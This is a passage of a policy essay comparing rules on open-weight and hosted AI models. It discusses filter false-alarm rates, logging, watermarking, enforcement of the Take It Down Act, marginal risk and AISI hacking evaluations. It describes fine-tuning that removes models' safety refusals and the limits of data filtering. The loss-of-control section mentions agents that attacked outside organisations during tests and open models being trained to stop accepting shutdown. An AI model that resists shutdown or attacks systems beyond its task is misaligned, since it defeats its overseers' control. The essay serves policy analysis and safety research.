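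A ban on downloads could therefore stop most American businesses from using a Chinese model, but it would do little to keep the model from someone who already intends to commit a crime.

### Filters and false alarms

When a model is hosted, the provider can see everything, so the difficulty in enforcing rules on outputs is knowing what to look at.

Providers commonly screen conversations with a classifier, a smaller model that scores each prompt or answer for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score passes a cut-off, the surrounding program blocks the answer or sends the conversation to a reviewer. Suppose a provider receives a billion prompts a day, of which one in a million is harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

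1,000 × 95% = 950 true alarms

999,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the detector sounds very accurate. If a reviewer takes a minute over each alarm, the provider needs more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days, and 50 harmful prompts still get through. Catching those 50 would barely change the share of false alarms or the number of reviewers needed, because harmless prompts are so numerous that they cause nearly all the alarms.

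A second detector can help. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it passes on about 900 of the true alarms and 1,000 of the false ones. Almost half the cases reviewers see would then be harmful. In practice the mistakes aren't independent, since a chemistry student's question that wrongly triggers one detector will probably trigger the other.

Watching accounts instead of single prompts helps for the same reason. Suppose 100 million people each send ten harmless prompts in a day. If false alarms were random, only about 12 people would trigger three or more, so a provider could look closely at every such account. But false alarms are concentrated among people such as nurses who ask about overdoses and security staff who study malicious code. When Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, tried to analyse the attack, filters on hosted models blocked the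 work, so its staff ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own systems instead.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the law requires the provider to do next. Refusing to answer a million harmless prompts a day affects only 0.1% of traffic, and most of those users will rephrase the question. But reporting a million innocent people to the police every day would be intolerable and would make the real cases hard to find. Mandatory filtering is therefore much more tolerable than mandatory reporting, unless the provider confirms each case before reporting it.

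### Logs, identity checks and marks

Filters try to stop a harmful answer, whereas logs help investigators find out afterwards who asked for it. Around the turn of the year, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Techdirt reports that police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after Musk's platform X had reported them. xAI has also sued a user, and victims are suing xAI. These cases needed no new investigative methods because xAI hosts Grok and had records of who had asked for what.

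A log identifies an account, and an identity check links the account to a person. Ansari points out that such checks are easier for training, where a few big customers sign long contracts, than for ordinary use, where programs send huge numbers of small requests. Many of those requests come through another company's app, so the provider may know the app's maker but not the person typing. An attacker can also use a stolen card, or spread a project over fifty accounts so that none of them looks suspicious.

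Marks on AI-generated content are meant to show where a file came from. One method for text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the program slightly favours one half when it picks each word. In a passage of 200 words, chance alone would put about 100 in the favoured half. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, so the text almost certainly carries the mark. Heavy paraphrasing can remove the mark, and anyone running open weights can generate text without it. A mark that survives shows that a machine made the text, but not whether the text is harmful or who requested it.

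This monitoring reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. In the example above, human reviewers would read about a million innocent conversations a day, some of them about illnesses, divorces or trouble with the police. Ansari notes that watching individual queries affects privacy far more directly than watching training runs, and that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology. A provider can reduce the intrusion by letting software do the first two rounds of screening, which would leave about 1,000 innocent conversations a day for people to read. It can also delete unflagged logs after a few weeks, but some investigations need older logs, and the longer a provider keeps them, the longer thieves or courts could obtain the private conversations they contain.

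### When the user runs the model

Duties to filter, log and check identity fall on whoever runs the model. A company that runs it for customers can carry them out, but users who run it on their own would have to report themselves.

Ansari's survey rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on running models. It finds that the technical building blocks for fifteen are already in commercial use, but that none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Controls on the surrounding platform can survive fine-tuning, unlike those inside the model. The ratings cover large commercial providers and mostly exclude privately run models. They are also largely one person's judgment, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

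Enforcement depends more on who runs a model than on whether its weights are public. A managed inference provider that runs Kimi K3 can filter and log it much like a closed model. A rule on outputs can cover that provider without a dispute over whether publishing the weights was lawful. The rule misses only users who run a model privately, but these include the attackers who have tried hardest to hide.

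Some private outputs may be beyond the law's reach even after the police find them. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes an August ruling by a federal appeals panel that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing the material. In most cases, though, the obstacle comes earlier, because nobody outside the home knows the image exists.

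### The record of the Take It Down Act

Publication changes that, because once somebody posts an image, the victim can complain and the police can start from the image instead of the model. The Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, therefore gives a fair idea of what an output law can achieve when most of the tools are out of reach.

James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under it. He harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated images, and posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse. According to the Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. With so many tools, a refusal by any one provider would hardly have slowed him. Police found him because a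 victim came forward, and a search of his phone revealed other victims.

Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September. The Act is less severe than that sentence suggests. It caps the penalty for publishing a forgery at two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child, so most of the sentence must rest on the other crimes he admitted, including cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children.

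In *The Rabbit Hole*, Beck counted at least two more defendants by July, both in New York. Prosecutors say one man's page of fake celebrity pornography had at least 2.1 million visits, and that the FBI identified him by matching his profile picture to his driving-licence records. The other allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, with some images made from high-school yearbook photographs. Beck concludes the Act helps against prolific offenders but doubts it will do much about an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a single image.

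The government has also reached websites abroad. In June it seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried hundreds of thousands of fake images of famous women. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police reported the site, American investigators gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and French police arrested a man in Nice. In September the Manhattan district attorney took down twelve more deepfake sites, which showed over 1,200 people. Greig (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* that the district attorney declined to say whether arrests would follow. Seizing a domain takes away the site's address but not its files, so an operator who remains free can try to repost them under another domain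 name.

The Act's duties on platforms have a thinner enforcement record. Since 19 May, a platform that ignores a valid removal request for 48 hours has risked a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC wrote to remind 15 large companies of their duties, then warned 12 "nudify" websites that they had no process for removal requests. The warnings covered the missing process but not the making of the images, so a site could presumably comply by adding a complaints form and still generate nude images from people's photographs. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints in late September, and the agency appears not to have sued any platform yet. Without figures on how many requests platforms receive and meet, outsiders can't tell how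 well the duty is working.

The duty also has technical and legal limits. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains that platforms must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies of an image they have removed. Software can do this by comparing digital fingerprints, but an edited copy may need a new request. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while one that wrongly keeps an unlawful image risks the penalty, so a cautious company will take down nearly anything that someone reports. This helps victims, but it also lets people get rid of lawful pictures that embarrass them.

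A state can instead ban the tool, as Minnesota has done with nudification technology. In July, xAI sued to block the law on First Amendment grounds. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who despises such apps, thinks the ban is so broad that xAI has a good case. Even if Minnesota wins, its law will be much easier to enforce against a company like xAI than against somebody running an open image model on a laptop.

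### The two kinds of rule against the four tests

In the table, "open-weight" means a model that people run on their own machines. An open-weight model on a commercial service belongs in the hosted columns for rules on outputs.

| Test | Rule on the model: hosted | Rule on the model: open-weight | Rule on outputs: hosted | Rule on outputs: open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the act | Large training runs, usually; small runs and thefts, often not | Publication, yes; private copying and fine-tuning, no | Yes, but most alarms are false if harmful requests are rare | Only after someone publishes or uses the output |
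| Identify who did it | The developer, yes; a thief, rarely | The original developer, usually; later modifiers, often not | The account, usually; the person behind it, less reliably | Sometimes, through ordinary police work |
| Reach that person | Yes, if the developer is in the country | Domestic developers and hosts, yes; foreign developers, hardly | The provider, if it is in the country; users abroad, with foreign help | Depends on where they live and whether that country helps |
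| Undo the result | The provider can change or withdraw the model, but not a stolen copy | No | The provider can block repeats, but not take back an answer | Platforms can remove copies they find; private copies remain |

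## Which kind of rule makes people safer?

A law can be easy to enforce and still prevent very little harm. If a regulator stops a company from publishing a model, but everyone who wanted it for a crime uses another model that works just as well, nobody is safer. The benefit of blocking a release depends on how much harm it would have added beyond what people could already do, which researchers call its marginal risk.

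### Measuring marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

The second forecast isn't zero, because criminals already have older open models, hosted models, search engines and textbooks. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into small businesses with existing tools, and 2% of them succeed. A new open model raises the success rate to 3% and makes attempts cheaper, so another 500 people join in:

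(1,500 × 3%) − (1,000 × 2%) = 45 − 20 = 25 extra break-ins a year

If a competitor would have published an equally good model a month later, this release adds only about two break-ins. The developer can fairly cite that figure, but a legislator deciding how to treat all such releases should use 25, because a rule that held back both models would prevent all 25.

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is an uplift trial. Researchers randomly give some volunteers the model and others only the existing tools, then compare how well they do on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps for building a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the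 internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models were much weaker than today's. To test an open release, researchers would also need a comparison group using a hosted model with its filters on, since many people would otherwise use that.

Trials like this are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from tests of what models can do and records of how criminals have used them. In 2024, NTIA advised against restricting open weights because it had too little evidence of marginal risk. There is more evidence now, mostly about hacking.

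### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models with closed models released before them. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks were within reach of a novice with some technical background, and the hardest required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

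AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, so AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

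Open models seem to be catching up with closed ones more generally, though the estimates use different methods. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at 4 to 8 months.

Nobody defends the simulated network, so these tests don't show how the models would do against an alert security team. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the measured gap may be slightly too wide.

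A lag in months is a poor guide to how much weaker a model is. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July, after closed models had improved sharply. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

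Closed models have since moved further ahead. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted flaw. If the lag stays the same, people may be able to download a comparable model around mid-2027. But AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps.

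Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, argues that filters on hosted models won't work in the long term, because small open models are just as good as the best closed ones and people will pass them around. Tests by AISI and CAISI contradict his claim about ability, at least for hacking. But those tests ran the American models with their safeguards off, whereas the public gets them with the safeguards on. A criminal only needs the best model that won't refuse, so an open model can add risk even when a stronger hosted model is on sale.

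Attacking with an open model can also be cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with either closed model.

### Do safeguards in open weights last?

Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually don't last. AISI says refusals barely impeded its tests of open models, and Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Hosted models have a similar weakness if the provider lets customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment that undid a hosted OpenAI model's safety training for less than 20 cents.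 But a provider can inspect the customer's training data or withdraw the service.

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others after removing documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. On one version of a test of biothreat knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and on unrelated subjects they did no worse than the unfiltered ones. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens, over ten times more than the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

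The filtered models still answered questions well about a relevant scientific abstract when the researchers put it in the prompt. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the information could read it without a model, which would limit how much extra help the model gives. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so when the information is spread across a hundred papers that a novice couldn't understand or combine.

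Researchers published three follow-ups in 2026. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during training, also pushed the model to get worse at predicting medical text (*DETER*).

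| Study | Largest model | Effect before tampering | Effort needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Chance-level score on one biothreat-knowledge test | Under $100, by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | As weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute | 10 times as much as for a leading method of removing knowledge after training |
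| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Only 36% of the usual gain from size in predicting the effects of viral mutations | About $80 at most |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Worse on medical text and exam questions | 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone |

The large multiples in the table don't mean that tampering is expensive. Rathi and Radford's 7,000 measures how much the model failed to learn, not how hard it is to teach the model afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi's model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one on that kind of text:

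6 × (1.03 × 10^9) × (2.09 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 operations

One modern chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could finish that in about half a minute, though a real run would be less efficient.

O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood 10,000 steps of tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that figure as roughly how much is needed to undo the safeguard. That many steps would take about ten hours on one rented chip. The estimate assumes that the attacker can fine-tune a model and has a suitable collection of dangerous text, which may be harder to get than the chip. Filtering should therefore stop a casual user but not a competent group with the right data.

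It might work better in larger models, since all three follow-ups found that filtering or suppression had a stronger effect as models grew. But the largest model in the table has about 1/400 as many weights as Kimi K3, so extrapolating to models of that size is very uncertain.

How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when developers can remove a whole scientific field, and worse for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It is therefore least promising in hacking, the field where tests have found open models most capable of causing harm. For biology, the burden is small enough to require filtering, since O'Brien and colleagues' method used less than 1% of the training compute.

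### Which models have people misused?

The clearest harm from open weights comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hosted models have also contributed, as the arrests of Grok users show.

The evidence on hacking is harder to divide between open and hosted models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarises a November blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Since September, the agency had seen attackers in several sectors using software that security testers designed for legitimate work, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using one such program, Artex. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of such attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".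 The resellers provide unauthorised access to hosted models, so some of these attacks involve hosted models, but Martin gives no breakdown.

The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave the typical attacker no new ability. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost less. AI's marginal risk came more from increasing the number of attacks than from changing what an attack could do. The agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But an old password that an organisation could once leave exposed for years without trouble may now be exploited within minutes.

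Misuse of hosted models is much better documented. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that misused Claude, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. About 67% used it to write malware and 6.5% to move through networks they had already entered. A state-sponsored group turned Anthropic's coding tool into an autonomous attack platform. Anthropic could count these accounts because it runs Claude, but nobody can compile a similar list for models on private machines. Attackers who know this may choose open models. Public records therefore probably understate misuse of open models, so legislators would learn very little from comparing the two totals.

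### Openness as a safety measure

Open weights can also prevent harm. After hosted models' filters blocked their investigation, Hugging Face's staff used an open model, GLM-5.2. With it, they analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and did in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The passwords and keys in the log never left the company. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

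Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could partly meet defenders' needs by approving them in advance and loosening their filters, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But a small company may not think to apply until somebody attacks it, and it would still have to send its secrets to the provider. Open models therefore have an advantage for defensive work. GLM-5.2 was also the most capable open model for hacking when AISI tested it, so a rule against publishing it would have kept it from both defenders and attackers.

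It is uncertain whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more at first, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. Chismon's prediction is about AI in general, not open models in particular.

Outside research is another benefit. AISI has a team whose work partly depends on access to weights, and Casper and colleagues say that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model nearly as capable as the leading ones. Researchers need the weights to examine a model's internals or find out how easily someone could retrain it, but they can do some work without them. For example, outside evaluators tested the hosted version of GPT-4o and found that it flattered its users. A developer could share the weights privately with some researchers, but it would then be choosing its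 own critics.

Open weights also spread power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but they can run one that somebody else has published. They can also keep using it if the provider or a foreign government withdraws it, whereas Fable's users lost access in June. They still depend on the publisher for the next version.

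The same paper argues that restricting open weights would push people towards unsupervised alternatives. Its evidence is indirect, since it relies on smugglers who evaded limits on chip exports and employees who used chatbots their companies had banned. These examples show that some people evade restrictions, but not how many would do so or whether total harm would rise.

The technology industry's July letter says that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since closed models carried it out.

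### Amodei's condition

In a July statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei denied that he wanted a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to attack anyone. He would require both open and closed models to be tested before release for hacking, biology and whether they behave as their developers intended. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

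He rejected the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He said tests, rather than assumptions, should settle such questions.

The condition could amount to a ban on some open models, though one based on evidence about each of them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei argued in June for giving the government power to block dangerous deployments. If the tests account for tampering, the most capable open models may fail them, as they might under the SAFE AI Act, while an equally capable hosted model passes. Anthropic would benefit commercially, which is a good reason for someone else to set the tests.

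Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten China too.

### Frequent harms and the effect of liability

Rules on outputs suit harms that happen often and leave a trail, such as abusive images and dangerous advice. Victims or their families usually notice the harm, and each case shows regulators and companies what went wrong. A company that hosts its model can then improve its filter for all users at once. Restricting the next image model would prevent few abusive images, because people already have models that can make them. A rule on the model makes more sense for versions built specifically for abuse.

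Liability could make companies act before the next case, but it is hard to tell how much it does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* asserts that liability gives commercial developers a reason to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. Two companies' behaviour is consistent with the first claim. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, Character Technologies said it would stop letting children have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

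The timing suggests that liability had an effect, but the companies were also facing bad publicity, a Senate hearing and an FTC inquiry. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering version of GPT-4o earlier that year without waiting for a lawsuit. To separate the effect of liability from these other pressures, researchers would need to compare similar developers under different liability rules, which is difficult because the few leading companies sell nearly everywhere. The EU's new product liability rules may allow a rough comparison of products launched before and after December 2026.

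Liability might also change conduct by driving suppliers out of a market, which is part of what happened with medical implants. In the early 1990s, after the maker of a failed jaw implant went bankrupt, patients sued the much larger companies that had supplied its materials. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that patenting of new implants fell sharply once suppliers faced this risk. The publisher of open weights is in a similar position, because it supplies a component to companies it doesn't control and may be the only one able to pay damages. It might respond to liability by testing more carefully or by not publishing at all.

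### Mass-casualty misuse

Waiting for cases doesn't work for a harm that is rare and irreversible. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 1 in 1,000 a year without a certain release and 1 in 100 with it. The chance of ten years without a pandemic is

0.999^10 ≈ 99% without the release

0.99^10 ≈ 90% with it

If a disaster is rare enough, ten years will probably pass without one even if releasing a model makes it ten times as likely. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that releasing the model is safe. The threat of damages also does little to deter a company if the harm would bankrupt it.

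With a hosted model, a duty to filter answers can prevent the first disaster. With open weights, the developer has to act before publication, by testing the model after hostile fine-tuning and by keeping dangerous biology out of the training data. The experiments suggest that filtering the training data would mainly stop people who lack the skill or data to reverse it. That is still useful, because a group that can assemble the data probably needs less help from the model. But people who know biology don't always know AI, and vice versa, so filtering would stop some capable biologists but not some capable programmers.

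Delaying publication of a model's weights protects more against hacking than against biological threats. If defenders get a new hosted model six months before attackers can download an equivalent, they can use it to find and repair many flaws. Six months is too short to develop and distribute vaccines against viruses that nobody has made yet. If a model could substantially help someone make such a virus, a safety rule would have to prevent its publication, at least until defences existed.

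### Loss of control

People lose control of a model when it acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they can't stop it. The closest real examples so far are the 2026 incidents in which agents attacked outside organisations during tests. Neither rules on publishing weights nor rules on answers to customers would have prevented those attacks.

Publishing a model's weights matters most after something has gone wrong. A company can shut off a hosted model everywhere, but each person running an open copy has to notice the problem and be willing to shut the copy down. Users can also train an open model to no longer accept being shut down, just as they can train it to no longer refuse requests. However, the largest models need dozens of expensive chips, which limits where a copy could run, and outside researchers with the weights may find the cause of the misbehaviour sooner.

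Tests like AISI's show what a model can do when told to attack a network, but not how likely it is to attack one without being told. To be useful against loss of control, a testing rule would have to require developers to measure both before they give a model tools and internet access, even inside the company.
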